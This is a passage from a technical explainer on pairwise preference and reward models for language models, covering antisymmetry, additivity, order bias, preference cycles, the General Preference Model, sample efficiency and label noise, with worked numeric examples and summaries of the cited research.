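Score differences also add up. For any three responses,

[r(a) − r(b)] + [r(b) − r(c)] = r(a) − r(c)

so the pair score satisfies f(a,c) = f(a,b) + f(b,c). With the earlier scores of 1.2 and 0.4 and a third response that scores −0.5, f(a,b) is 0.8 and f(b,c) is 0.9. The model must then give f(a,c) the value 1.7, a probability of 0.85. It cannot learn a different value for the third comparison without changing at least one of the first two.

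Mathematicians call this additivity condition Sincov's equation. *Sincov's inequalities on topological spaces* (Fechner, 2018) also gives a multiplicative version, which applies to odds. In the example, the odds of 2.23 for a over b and 2.46 for b over c multiply to 5.47 for a over c. Every solution of the multiplicative version is a ratio u(a)/u(b), except the function that is zero everywhere, which odds can never be. The logarithm of that ratio is a score difference.

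So the converse also holds, and any additive pair score is a score difference. To prove it, choose any response o as a reference and define r(a) = f(a,o). Additivity says that

f(a,o) = f(a,b) + f(b,o)

Rearranging gives f(a,b) = f(a,o) − f(b,o) = r(a) − r(b). *Atlas as solution of Sincov's inequality* (2016) also fixes one index to solve a more general form of the equation.

Additivity, f(a,b) + f(b,c) = f(a,c), implies antisymmetry, so the proof doesn't assume it separately. Setting all three responses equal gives 2f(a,a) = f(a,a), so f(a,a) = 0. Setting c equal to a then gives f(a,b) + f(b,a) = 0.

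Choosing a different reference response o′ adds the same constant, f(o,o′), to every score, so the differences between scores don't change. Statisticians often choose a reference this way. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* fits Thurstone's model to the choices of 303 students in Vienna, who compared six universities for a semester abroad. With Stockholm's score fixed at 0, London scores 0.982 and Paris 0.561, so the model's probability that a student prefers London to Paris is 66%. The zero point is arbitrary because a student who likes all six universities could make the same choices as one who dislikes them all.

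Log-odds add in this way only when the model uses the logistic curve. In Thurstone's model, score differences of 0.8 and 0.9 give log-odds of 1.31 and 1.49, which sum to 2.80, but the combined difference of 1.7 gives log-odds of 3.07. The model is still antisymmetric because its log-odds change sign when the score difference does.

Additivity is a much stronger assumption than antisymmetry, and also stronger than transitivity. Suppose f(a,b) is 0.8, f(b,c) is 0.9 and f(a,c) is 1.2, with the signs reversed when the responses are swapped. These pair scores are antisymmetric and rank the responses consistently, but no set of scalar scores reproduces them under the Bradley-Terry formula, because f(a,c) would have to be 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. The least-squares fit spreads the error evenly across the three pairs and gives 0.63, 0.73 and 1.37.

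Matching only the verdicts is easier. Köppel and colleagues show that score differences can reproduce any consistent ranking of a finite set, including one with ties, by giving higher-ranked items larger scores. They add that the scoring function may have to be arbitrarily complex.

The meaning of "transitive" varies between fields. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) describes a game as an antisymmetric function of two players, and calls it transitive only if the function is the difference between the two players' ratings. By that definition, the pair scores 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2 are not transitive, although a beats b, b beats c and a beats c.

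### Subtractions that depend on the slot

A formula can contain a minus sign between two scores and still violate antisymmetry. Suppose a model uses one network for the first slot and another for the second:

f(a,b) = r1(a) − r2(b)

Swapping the responses gives r1(b) − r2(a), and the two pair scores add up to

[r1(a) − r2(a)] + [r1(b) − r2(b)]

The slot part S(a,b) is half the sum of f(a,b) and f(b,a). For example, if the first network gives a and b scores of 1.2 and 0.4 and the second gives them 1.0 and 0.5, then f(a,b) is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, f(b,a) is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, and the slot part is 0.05. The slot part is zero for every pair, including a response paired with itself, only if each response gets the same score from both networks.

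The antisymmetric part is still a score difference. It equals the difference between the two responses' average scores across the networks, which here is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65.

Sharing the weights doesn't prevent this problem if the network's input identifies the response's slot. Suppose a program writes "Response 1:" before one response and "Response 2:" before the other, then scores them separately. The label can affect the score, so the network can behave like two different scoring functions even though it has one set of weights.

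Adding a nonzero constant to the difference breaks antisymmetry, because the constant acts as the order term d in Davidson and Beaver's model. This is why Köppel and colleagues leave the constant out of their output neuron. A constant inside the shared scoring network preserves antisymmetry because it appears in both scores and cancels.

A constant outside the network is especially damaging if the data always list the winner first. Increasing the constant reduces the loss on every record, so training can keep raising it until the model chooses the first response almost regardless of the scores.

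A constant attached to the winner instead of a slot does not cause this problem. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a loss from Meta's Llama 2 project that subtracts a margin from the winner's lead. The margin is larger when annotators report a stronger preference, so the model has to separate the scores further. The margins tested included 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The winner keeps its margin when the responses swap places, so the loss is the same in both orders.

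### Thresholds for graded labels

Afsharrad and colleagues object that such margins are arbitrary and that no model of how people assign grades justifies them. Their alternative learns the boundaries between grades from the data. The labels run from −3 (the first response is significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Six thresholds divide the score differences into seven intervals, one per grade. For a score difference s, the probability that an annotator's grade falls below a threshold ζ is sigmoid(ζ − s).

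A smaller scale shows how the thresholds affect antisymmetry. Take five grades with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and let a lead b by 0.8. With a first, the model gives these probabilities:

| Grade for a | Probability |
|---|---|
| Much better | 0.23 |
| Slightly better | 0.34 |
| Equal | 0.21 |
| Slightly worse | 0.16 |
| Much worse | 0.06 |

Putting b first reverses the order of the probabilities, so b is "much worse" with probability 0.23. The order reverses because the thresholds are symmetric around zero.

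If the top threshold moves from 2 to 2.5 and the others stay the same, the chance that annotators grade a as much better falls to 0.15 when a comes first, but stays at 0.23 when a comes second. The chance that they prefer a by any amount is 0.57 in both orders. A researcher who checked only which response won would miss this order effect, because it changes only the reported strength of the preference.

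Afsharrad and colleagues train both a symmetric and an asymmetric model. The symmetric model requires ζ₋ₖ = −ζₖ, which leaves three thresholds to learn on the seven-grade scale, while the asymmetric model learns all six independently. Their Theorem 3.2 shows that the thresholds must be symmetric if the probability of grade k at a score difference of s always equals the probability of grade −k at a difference of −s.

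The proof starts with the extreme grades. The probability of the top grade K at difference s is sigmoid(s − ζ_K), and the probability of the bottom grade at difference −s is sigmoid(s + ζ₋K). If grading is symmetric, these probabilities are equal, and because the sigmoid never takes the same value twice, ζ₋K must be −ζ_K. Repeating the argument for each grade toward the middle fixes the other thresholds in the same way. The theorem assumes symmetric grading and does not show that people grade this way.

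Afsharrad and colleagues allow asymmetric thresholds because people may grade asymmetrically. Annotators might be more cautious about strongly endorsing a response than about strongly criticizing one, and psychologists have documented related tendencies such as loss aversion and negativity bias. This explanation is incomplete, because calling the first response much better also means calling the second much worse. Caution about endorsement produces unequal thresholds only if annotators treat the grade as a judgment of the response in one particular position, for example because the form asks how good Response 1 is relative to Response 2. In that case, the asymmetry comes from the order of the responses and isn't part of the annotator's preference.

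Afsharrad and colleagues found that the symmetric model had the higher average score in 10 of 12 combinations of base model, training dataset and benchmark, which they take as a sign that human preferences are symmetric. This evidence is indirect because the benchmarks measure how well the scores rank responses, not how people use the grades. Comparing the asymmetric model's learned thresholds would be a more direct test. If annotators treat both slots alike, each positive threshold should be close to the negative of its counterpart.

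Unequal thresholds make the predicted grades depend on the order of the responses, but they do not affect the underlying scalar scores. A developer can discard the thresholds after training and compare responses by r(a) − r(b), which is antisymmetric.

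## Antisymmetric models that can represent cycles

A model that subtracts two scores ranks all the responses to a prompt from best to worst. A group may have no such ranking, even if each member does. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. Suppose a third of the raters rank three responses in the order a, b, c, a third rank them b, c, a, and a third rank them c, a, b. Two of the three groups put a above b, two put b above c, and two put c above a. Each of these preferences therefore has probability 2/3, and together they form a cycle.

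Munos and colleagues obtained these probabilities from groups that were each split on two of the pairs. In this version, every rater has a complete and consistent ranking, so the cycle comes entirely from combining the rankings.

The cycle is again antisymmetric, but a scalar score can match at most two of the three majorities, because a score that puts a above b and b above c must also put a above c. A model that ranks the responses in the order a, b, c agrees with 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 of the raters on the three pairs, an average of 56%. A model that follows the majority on every pair agrees with 67%.

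Changing the curve that turns scores into probabilities doesn't let a model represent cycles. Liu and colleagues require only that the response the majority prefers gets the higher score, and they prove that, if no pair is tied, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

Longer cycles always contain a cycle of three. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a cycle. If a beats c, then a, c and d form one.

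The frequency of cycles is harder to establish. Liu and colleagues divided a population at random among the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. They also prove that when three or more raters rank responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This holds when all rankings are equally likely, and also under the Luce model, in which raters build a ranking by repeatedly drawing from the remaining responses in proportion to fixed weights.

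Their conclusion that reward models cannot accurately capture human preferences is stronger than the theorem supports. In the Luce model, the probability that a rater puts a above b is a's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the score. The population's preferences therefore contain no cycles. Cycles appear because a small panel of raters produces chance majorities among responses of similar quality. A scalar model that recovered the weights would disagree with some of the panel's majorities but represent the population's preferences correctly.

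### Splitting a table into scores and a cycle

A set of preferences can be partly cyclic. *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced a way to measure how much of the set can be explained by giving each response a score. The method arranges the pair scores in a table and splits the table into differences between response scores and a cyclic remainder. It adapts the Hodge decomposition from geometry, which separates a flow into a part that runs downhill and a part that circulates.

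Take f(a,b) = 2, f(b,c) = 2 and f(a,c) = 1. Antisymmetry fills in the rest of the table:

| First response | against a | against b | against c | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| c | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

When the table has no missing pairs, the row means are the scores that fit it best by least squares. They are a version of the Borda count, a voting method. The scores 1, 0 and −1 predict a lead of 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c, and 2 for a over c. Subtracting these predictions from the actual pair scores leaves 1, 1 and −1, so in the remainder a leads b by 1, b leads c by 1, and c leads a by 1. This is a cycle of strength 1.

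The strength can also be found directly by adding the pair scores around the loop:

f(a,b) + f(b,c) + f(c,a) = 2 + 2 − 1 = 3

Jiang and colleagues call this sum the curl. Score differences always add up to 0 around a loop, so the 3 comes entirely from the remainder, which is 1 for each of the three pairs.

The two parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up. The squared pair scores total 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, of which the score difference accounts for 6, or two thirds, and the cycle for 3. Jiang and colleagues use the size of the remainder, here the cycle, to judge how far to trust the ranking.

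The verdicts can give a consistent ranking even when the remainder is cyclic. In this table a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, although the strengths don't add up. The pair scores 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2 from the discussion of additivity also contain a cycle of strength 0.17, which is far too weak to reverse any verdict. The verdicts form a cycle only when the remainder is larger than the score difference on some pair.

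Cycles may also occur only among closely matched options. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets whose majority preferences form one cycle over hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another over caviar, foie gras and truffles. Nearly all of them prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. A scalar score would correctly rank the second group above the first and fail only within each group.

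If some pairs are missing, row means no longer give the best scores, so the method solves a least-squares problem over the available pairs instead. Checking every group of three items can then miss a cycle. Jiang and colleagues show an inconsistent loop of six items in which every trio with all three pairs compared is consistent.

Ordinary preference data contain even fewer loops. If each response appears in only one comparison, the comparisons never form a loop, so the dataset cannot reveal a cycle and some set of scalar scores fits every pair exactly. When one contractor ranks several responses, as in the data collected for InstructGPT, the resulting comparisons form loops but the preferences are never cyclic, because a ranking puts all the responses in a single order. Testing directly for cycles requires several raters to compare every pair within the same set of three or more responses.

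Balduzzi and colleagues prove a version of the split for infinitely many players. Every antisymmetric function is the sum of a score difference and a cyclic part, where a player's score is its average result against the population. The scores therefore depend on which players are in the population. If the table above contained two identical copies of c, the row means would be 1 for a, 0.5 for b and −0.75 for each copy of c. The score difference between a and b would fall from 1 to 0.5, although f(a,b) would still be 2. When a table is a pure score difference, adding copies doesn't change the differences between scores.

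### Rules for building antisymmetric functions

To represent the cyclic part, a model needs a pair score that is antisymmetric but not additive. There are several simple ways to build one. The most general starts with any function g of two responses and subtracts its value in the opposite order:

f(a,b) = g(a,b) − g(b,a)

Subtracting g(b,a) from g(a,b) gives an antisymmetric score f(a,b). If g(a,b) is 1.5 and g(b,a) is 0.4, then f(a,b) is 1.1 and f(b,a) is −1.1. Every antisymmetric function can be written this way, since g can be half of f. The Bradley-Terry pair score is the case where g(a,b) = r(a). Engineers can also apply the subtraction to a trained pair model at run time by running it twice per pair, once in each order.

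Another way to get an antisymmetric score is to pass an existing one through an odd function, a function h with h(−z) = −h(z). Swapping the responses changes the sign of the input and therefore of the output. If h always increases, it can change the strength of a preference but not its direction, so a score difference passed through it still cannot produce a cycle. In Thurstone's model, for example, the log-odds are an increasing odd function of the score difference.

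A model that gives each response a single number can still produce cycles if it scores pairs with an odd function of the difference that both rises and falls, such as sine. For example, if a, b and c have the angles 0°, 120° and 240°, and f(a,b) is the sine of the difference (b's angle minus a's), then f(a,b), f(b,c) and f(c,a) are all about 0.87, which makes a cycle. Cycles are impossible if the pair score always rises with the difference between the two numbers.

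Multiplying an antisymmetric score by a symmetric weight, one with w(a,b) = w(b,a), also preserves antisymmetry. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, use such a weight to correct a fault in Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which trains a policy on the estimated win rates of its own responses. They found that PairRM often gave one response a large advantage when the two meant almost the same thing. Their correction computes a similarity S between 0 and 1 and shrinks the win probability toward 1/2:

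corrected P(a,b) = 1/2 + (1 − S)[P(a,b) − 1/2]

If P(a,b) is 0.9 and S is 0.95, the corrected probability is 0.52. Swapping the responses gives P(b,a) = 0.1, which is corrected to 0.48, so the two probabilities still add up to 1. Chen and colleagues prove that the win rates of two policies against each other also add up to 1 after the correction, which the theory behind SPPO requires.

Their proof assumes that the probabilities are antisymmetric before the correction, but PairRM reads both responses in one input, which doesn't guarantee this. If it gives a a 0.9 chance when a comes first and b a 0.3 chance when b comes first, the two add up to 1.2 instead of the 1 that antisymmetry requires. With S at 0.5, the corrected values are 0.7 and 0.4, which add up to 1.1, so the correction halves the violation but doesn't remove it.

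The sum of antisymmetric functions is also antisymmetric, and such sums can explain how cycles arise. Suppose c scores 3 on honesty, a scores 2 and b scores 1, while on helpfulness b scores 3 and c scores 1. If raters judge a against b and c against a by honesty, but b against c by helpfulness, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Each criterion contributes an ordinary score difference, and the cycle arises because the weights on the criteria vary from pair to pair. A single person who shifts criteria in this way can also have cyclic preferences.

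### The General Preference Model

The General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues can represent cycles even though it processes each response separately. It is built like a scalar reward model, except that its output layer turns the language model's final state into a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of a single score.

In the simplest version the embedding of response a is a pair of numbers, (x(a), y(a)). To compare a with b, the model multiplies a's embedding by the matrix

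[0 −1]
[1  0]

This turns the embedding by 90 degrees, from (x, y) to (−y, x). The model then multiplies the result by b's embedding, number by number, and adds the products:

f(a,b) = x(a)y(b) − y(a)x(b)

Swapping the responses gives x(b)y(a) − y(b)x(a), which has the same two products with opposite signs. The score is therefore antisymmetric whatever embeddings the network produces, and a response compared with itself scores 0. The matrix is called skew-symmetric because flipping it across its diagonal changes the sign of every entry.

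Bradley-Terry is the special case in which the second number is constant. With embeddings (r(a), 1) and (r(b), 1), the formula gives r(a) − r(b). Replacing the 1s with another constant c multiplies this difference by c.

If both embeddings have length 1, the pair score is the sine of the angle from a to b. Place three embeddings 120 degrees apart:

- a = (1, 0)
- b = (−0.5, 0.866)
- c = (−0.5, −0.866)

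Then f(a,b) is 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866. The same calculation gives 0.866 for f(b,c) and f(c,a), so a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each with probability 0.70. Balduzzi and colleagues had already used this formula, which they called the disc game, with rock, paper and scissors placed 120 degrees apart in the same way. If all the embeddings span less than half a circle, the preferences form an ordinary ranking.

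Two numbers per response are enough to represent any antisymmetric table of scores for three responses. For example, the embeddings (1, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 1) reproduce the pair scores 2, 2 and 1 exactly, which no set of scalar scores could do.

Larger sets of responses may need embeddings with more than two numbers. The full model splits each embedding into k pairs, applies the formula to each pair, multiplies each result by a weight that depends only on the prompt, and adds the weighted results. The weights don't change when the responses are swapped, so the model is still antisymmetric. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different pairs may come to represent different qualities, such as helpfulness or style.

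They prove that embeddings of this kind can represent any antisymmetric table. For K responses, the construction uses K pairs of numbers. Response i gets half of its row of the table as its x values. Its y values are all 0 except for a 1 in position i. When the formula compares i with j, the first product picks out half of f(i,j) and the second picks out half of f(j,i). Subtracting gives

f(i,j)/2 − f(j,i)/2 = f(i,j)

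This construction stores the whole table in the embeddings, so the theorem shows that suitable embeddings exist, not that a network can learn them from text. The required embedding size also grows with the number of responses. When the number of responses K is even, a smaller construction needs K numbers per response instead of 2K, but a model with a fixed embedding size still cannot represent every possible table for a large enough set of responses.

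The General Preference Model is attractive in practice because, like a scalar reward model, it needs only 16 runs for 16 responses. The 120 comparisons between their embeddings are then trivial arithmetic. Because it processes each response separately, the order of the responses can't affect the result, but it also can't check one answer directly against the other.

### What the experiments found

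To test the model on cycles, Zhang and colleagues built cyclic preferences from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They chose sets of responses whose ratings form a cycle when different criteria decide different pairs, and used the resulting preferences as labels. This produced four datasets of 216 to 363 examples each. They trained both kinds of model from Gemma-2B-it, a small open language model, for 50 passes through the data.

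The General Preference Model reached 100% accuracy on all four datasets, while the Bradley-Terry model scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. A scalar score can get at most 66.7% of a complete three-way cycle right, so the best Bradley-Terry results were close to that limit. The experiment shows that a network can learn embeddings that form cycles. It doesn't show how often people's preferences are cyclic, because the researchers created the cycles by switching criteria. The test pairs also came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so the 100% doesn't show that the model would recognize cycles in new material.

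The researchers also ran a more ordinary test on RewardBench, a benchmark of reward models that covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. They trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 comparisons. With Gemma-2B-it, the General Preference Model averaged 82.29% and Bradley-Terry 74.85%. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the General Preference Model averaged 91.90% and Bradley-Terry 90.56%.

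These are the best results from four embedding sizes, so the gains look slightly larger than if the size had been fixed in advance. With the smallest embedding, two numbers per response, the averages were 80.33% and 91.37%, still ahead of Bradley-Terry. The advantage is less secure on the larger model, Llama. Zhang and colleagues also tried removing the prompt-dependent weights, removing the step that scales every embedding to length 1, and removing both. Three of the 16 Llama versions scored below Bradley-Terry, while all 16 Gemma versions stayed well above it.

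The gains probably have little to do with cycles. RewardBench consists mainly of separate pairs, each with one correct verdict, and scalar scores can fit any collection of separate pairs. A richer output layer may be easier to train or generalize better. The General Preference Model also divided its scores by 0.1 before computing the loss, while Bradley-Terry did not, so the ability to represent cycles was not the only difference between the two designs.

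Zhang and colleagues then used both kinds of model to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct as a policy. They tried two training methods, SPPO and their own General Preference Optimization (GPO), with two sizes of preference model, and ran three rounds of training each time. GPT-4-turbo compared the resulting responses with its own on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of instruction following.

The General Preference Model produced a higher raw win rate in all 12 comparisons, by between 0.7 and 4.9 percentage points. But it also produced longer responses, and automated judges tend to favor length. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for this, was lower than with Bradley-Terry in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The most extreme case was the third round of GPO with the larger preference model:

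| Preference model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 38.56% | 40.37% | 1,969 |
| General Preference Model | 41.54% | 38.98% | 3,249 |

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers individually, the policy trained with the General Preference Model in this case scored 7.54 out of 10, against 8.26 for the Bradley-Terry version and 8.03 for the model before training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the embeddings may capture the value of comprehensive answers. The length-controlled results are more consistent with the policy gaining much of its advantage by writing longer answers. When the researchers added a length correction to GPO, the length-controlled rates were almost identical, at 45.55% and 45.51%.

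There is also a mathematical reason not to credit these gains to cycles. GPO samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each one by its average pair score against the whole sample. That average is the row mean from the Hodge decomposition. The cyclic part of every row averages to zero, so within a sample the policy receives ordinary scalar scores. The cyclic part can matter only as the policy, and therefore the sample, changes. This is how some methods arrive at a policy that mixes the responses in a cycle instead of settling on one.

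### What the extra freedom costs

A model that can represent more kinds of preference may need more labels to learn them. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) argue this in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* with a simple example. In it, n raters label every pair of K responses to one prompt, and the true preferences come from scalar scores through the linear formula P(a,b) = 1/2 + r(a) − r(b).

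An unrestricted estimator treats each pair separately and uses the fraction of its n labels that favor a. A scalar estimator instead averages all the comparisons involving each response to estimate its score, then subtracts the scores. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error on any pair is no more than

unrestricted: √[ln(K(K − 1)/δ) / (2n)]

scalar: √[2(K − 1) ln(2K/δ) / (nK²)]

With K = 16 responses, 100 labels per pair and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.21 for the unrestricted estimator and 0.09 for the scalar one. With 64 responses, the limits are 0.24 and 0.05. Their ratio grows roughly in proportion to √K because the scalar estimator pools K − 1 comparisons for each response, while the unrestricted one uses only a single pair's labels.

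The actual errors differ in this example, although comparing their upper limits doesn't prove it. If every pair's labels are about equally noisy, the standard error of the scalar estimate for a pair is smaller by a factor of √(K/2), which is 2.8 for 16 responses.

The scalar estimator has this advantage only when a scalar score can represent the true preferences. In the Condorcet cycle, every row mean is zero, so the scalar estimator predicts 1/2 for each pair. The true probability is 2/3, and more labels do not reduce this error of 0.17. At the same 95% confidence, the unrestricted estimator's error bound falls below 0.17 once each pair has 87 labels.

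Formenti and colleagues present the example as a reason why general preference models can be easier for a policy to exploit. It doesn't carry over directly to the General Preference Model, which also pools information. Each response has one embedding, and every comparison involving that response helps to determine it. Counting the numbers that can vary independently in a table of pair scores shows how much freedom each design has, before any limit on the length of the embeddings:

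| Design | 16 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 15 | 99 |
| Embedding of 2 numbers | 29 | 197 |
| Embedding of 8 numbers | 92 | 764 |
| Unrestricted table | 120 | 4,950 |

For a fixed embedding size, the count grows in proportion to the number of responses, as it does for a scalar score, rather than with its square. The extra error should therefore depend mainly on the embedding size, though the count does not prove an error bound. The √K argument applies again if the embedding grows with the number of responses until it can represent every table. The expressiveness theorem requires this growth, so a fully general model loses the savings of a small embedding.

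Real networks, including pair models, share weights across prompts and infer preferences from text, which further complicates the comparison. In the RewardBench experiments, enlarging the embedding from two numbers to eight raised the Llama model's average from 91.37% to 91.90%, while the Gemma model did best with six. With 80,000 training comparisons, the extra dimensions did not visibly reduce accuracy.

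## What the constraint gains and costs in learning from data

A pair model without built-in antisymmetry has even more freedom than the General Preference Model, because it can learn a different answer for each order of the two responses. Splitting its pair score into the antisymmetric part A and the slot part S shows the drawback of this freedom.

The log-odds in favor of a are f(a,b) = A + S when a is in the first slot and −f(b,a) = A − S when b is. The slot part, S, raises the log-odds for a in one order and lowers them by the same amount in the other.

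### Removing the slot part

Suppose every comparison is equally likely to appear in either order, and swapping the responses reverses the label. Let y be +1 if a wins and −1 if b wins. The average loss over the two orders is

½ℓ(y(A + S)) + ½ℓ(y(A − S))

where ℓ is a loss function such as the Bradley-Terry loss, ℓ(z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)). This loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its curve never passes below the curve. The average loss at two points is therefore at least the loss at their midpoint, which is the simplest case of Jensen's inequality. The midpoint here is yA, so

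½ℓ(y(A + S)) + ½ℓ(y(A − S)) ≥ ℓ(yA)

Replacing any model f with A therefore never raises the expected loss. In *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) prove the general version for outputs that should stay the same when the input changes, such as the label of a rotated photograph. The same proof works for outputs that should change sign.

For example, if A is 1.1, S is 0.5 and a wins, the losses in the two orders are 0.18 and 0.44, which average 0.31. Without the slot part, the loss is 0.29 in both orders. When S is small, removing the slot part lowers the average loss by roughly S²p(1 − p)/2, where p is the sigmoid of A. For S = 0.5, the reduction is about 0.031 on an evenly matched pair but only 0.002 on a pair where the model gives one response a 98% chance of winning.

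The argument fails for accuracy because counting mistakes is not a convex loss. Suppose a is the better response, f(a,b) is 1 and f(b,a) is 3. The model prefers whichever response comes first, so it is right in one of the two orders. But A is (1 − 3)/2 = −1, which favors b in both orders, so removing the slot part reduces accuracy on this pair from 50% to zero. The Bradley-Terry loss still falls, from 1.68 to 1.31, because the model no longer gives the better response only a 5% chance in one of the orders. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) also gives counterexamples for non-convex losses. Removing the slot part improves accuracy only if the stronger preference tends to be correct when the two orders give conflicting preferences.

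### How large the gain is

With squared loss, removing the slot part S lowers the mean loss by exactly the mean of S². If the model is predicting a number t, such as how strongly people prefer a, its squared errors in the two orders are (t − A − S)² and (t − A + S)², which average to (t − A)² + S².

*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) proves this for any equivariant target, meaning one whose output changes in a fixed way when the input is transformed. Changing sign after a swap is one of the simplest cases. The proof relies on the two parts being orthogonal, which holds here because the product of A and S changes sign when the responses are swapped and so averages to zero over data that contain both orders equally. Confusingly, the paper uses "anti-symmetric" for the part that averaging removes, which here is the slot part.

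They also calculate the expected gain for linear regression with independent, normally distributed inputs. Their formula applies to a simple pair model that describes each response with m numbers and predicts the preference with a weighted sum of all 2m. The model is antisymmetric only if each weight for the second response is the negative of the matching weight for the first. With n labels and noise of variance σ², removing the slot part is expected to save

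σ²m/(n − 2m − 1)

provided n is greater than 2m + 1. With 100 numbers per response, 1,000 labels and σ² = 1, the saving is 0.125. That is half of the 0.25 that the unconstrained model's error adds to the unavoidable noise. With 10,000 labels the saving is still half, but only 0.010, because there is little error left to remove. Fitting the model to the differences between the two responses' numbers, which builds the constraint in from the start, does slightly better. It leaves an error of 0.111 with 1,000 labels, against 0.125 when the slot part is removed afterwards.

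Gains can be much larger for other symmetries. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to recognize ten kinds of household object from laser scans, which list points in an arbitrary order. An ordinary network had an error rate of 0.2% on its training scans and 65% on new ones. A network designed to ignore the order of the points had an error rate of 24% on its training scans and 24.5% on new ones. This result is a poor guide to the gain for reward models, because a pair of responses has only two possible orders, far fewer than the points in a scan.

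All of this assumes that labels reverse when the responses are swapped. Randomizing the order doesn't guarantee that, because raters may favor a slot. Suppose the target includes a rater effect d that favors the first slot. The slot part S then contributes (S − d)² to the model's average squared error, and removing it changes this contribution to d². Removing it therefore worsens the forecast of what raters will click whenever S is between 0 and 2d, but doesn't change the estimate of which response they prefer.

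Adding a swapped copy of each comparison, with the label reversed, makes the data symmetric even if the raters' judgments depended on the order of the responses. Pahikkala, Viljanen and colleagues (2015), in *Spectral Analysis of Symmetric and Anti-Symmetric Pairwise Kernels*, call these copies virtual examples. They make a linear model with a strictly convex loss antisymmetric, because removing any part of the score that doesn't reverse when the responses are swapped gives another linear model with a lower loss. They don't guarantee antisymmetry in a neural network, because the same architecture may be unable to compute the antisymmetric part of the network's score, and training may not find it even if it can.

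Lyle and colleagues showed this problem with networks trained on rotated images of handwritten digits. The networks learned to give nearly the same output for every rotation of a new digit. On rotated pictures of clothing, their outputs varied more from one rotation to another as training went on. A pair model trained on swapped copies could similarly be consistent on the kinds of response it was trained on and inconsistent on others.

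### What the constraint rules out

Antisymmetry doesn't prevent kernel methods from learning real preferences. These methods make predictions from the similarity between new examples and training examples. *Symmetric and antisymmetric properties of solutions to kernel-based machine learning problems* (2016) explains that a suitable antisymmetric kernel can approximate any continuous antisymmetric function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs. Pahikkala and colleagues show that making a kernel antisymmetric also reduces its effective dimension, a measure of how many independent patterns the method can fit to the data, so the method has fewer ways to fit noise.

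Subtracting two scores restricts a model further and can save more data. Sun and colleagues prove an error bound for a Bradley-Terry network that reads an embedding of d numbers for each response. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks with the number of labels n as

n^(−k/(k + d))

where k is larger when the true reward is smoother and extreme preferences are rarer. The standard bound for a network that reads both embeddings at once has 2d in place of d. If k is 4 and d is 8, halving the bound takes 8 times as many labels for the Bradley-Terry network and 32 times as many for the joint one.

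This difference comes mainly from assuming that each response has its own score, which also rules out cycles. Antisymmetry alone does not explain it, because a general antisymmetric function still depends on all 2d numbers, and knowing its value in one order gives only its value in the other.

### Errors that depend on the slot

Antisymmetry also affects how wrong labels influence training. In the simulation by Nishimori and colleagues described earlier, the second item was better in 20% of pairs, and half of those pairs had wrong labels. The other 80% had correct labels, so 10% of all labels were wrong. Swapping the two items in a random half of the pairs spread these errors evenly over both slots without changing the expected loss. Their lemma extends this result from score differences to any antisymmetric score.

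The swapping step is correct for any loss function, and 10% is the correct average error rate. But that average determines the expected loss only if errors are no more common on pairs with large score gaps than on pairs with small ones. Since the error rate depends on which slot holds the better item, this condition requires that the better item's slot be unrelated to the size of the gap.

The effect of label errors depends on which pairs they fall on. Suppose the better response's reward is higher by 3 in the 80% of pairs where it comes first, but by only 0.5 in the 20% where it comes second, and that 10% of all labels are wrong. If all the errors fall on the pairs with the smaller gap, a model that has learned these gaps exactly has an expected Bradley-Terry loss of 0.18. If the errors are spread evenly over all the pairs, its loss is 0.38. The first case has the lower loss, but half the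 labels on its close pairs are wrong, so those labels contain no information about which response is better. In the second case, 90% of the labels on the close pairs are right, so a model can still learn from them.

The proof in the paper's appendix derives the average error rate but doesn't state this condition. The paper acknowledges that it assumes errors are unrelated to the particular pair, and that real annotators make more mistakes on similar responses. But the condition can fail even when the error rate depends only on the slot. If the two items' scores are normally distributed and the first item wins 80% of the time, its average lead when it wins is about twice its average deficit when it loses. A dataset that always lists the stronger system's answers first could easily have this pattern.

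Randomly assigning slots when collecting the data makes the slot unrelated to the gap, so the lemma holds exactly. Swapping the pairs afterwards doesn't help, because the labels already contain the errors.

### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

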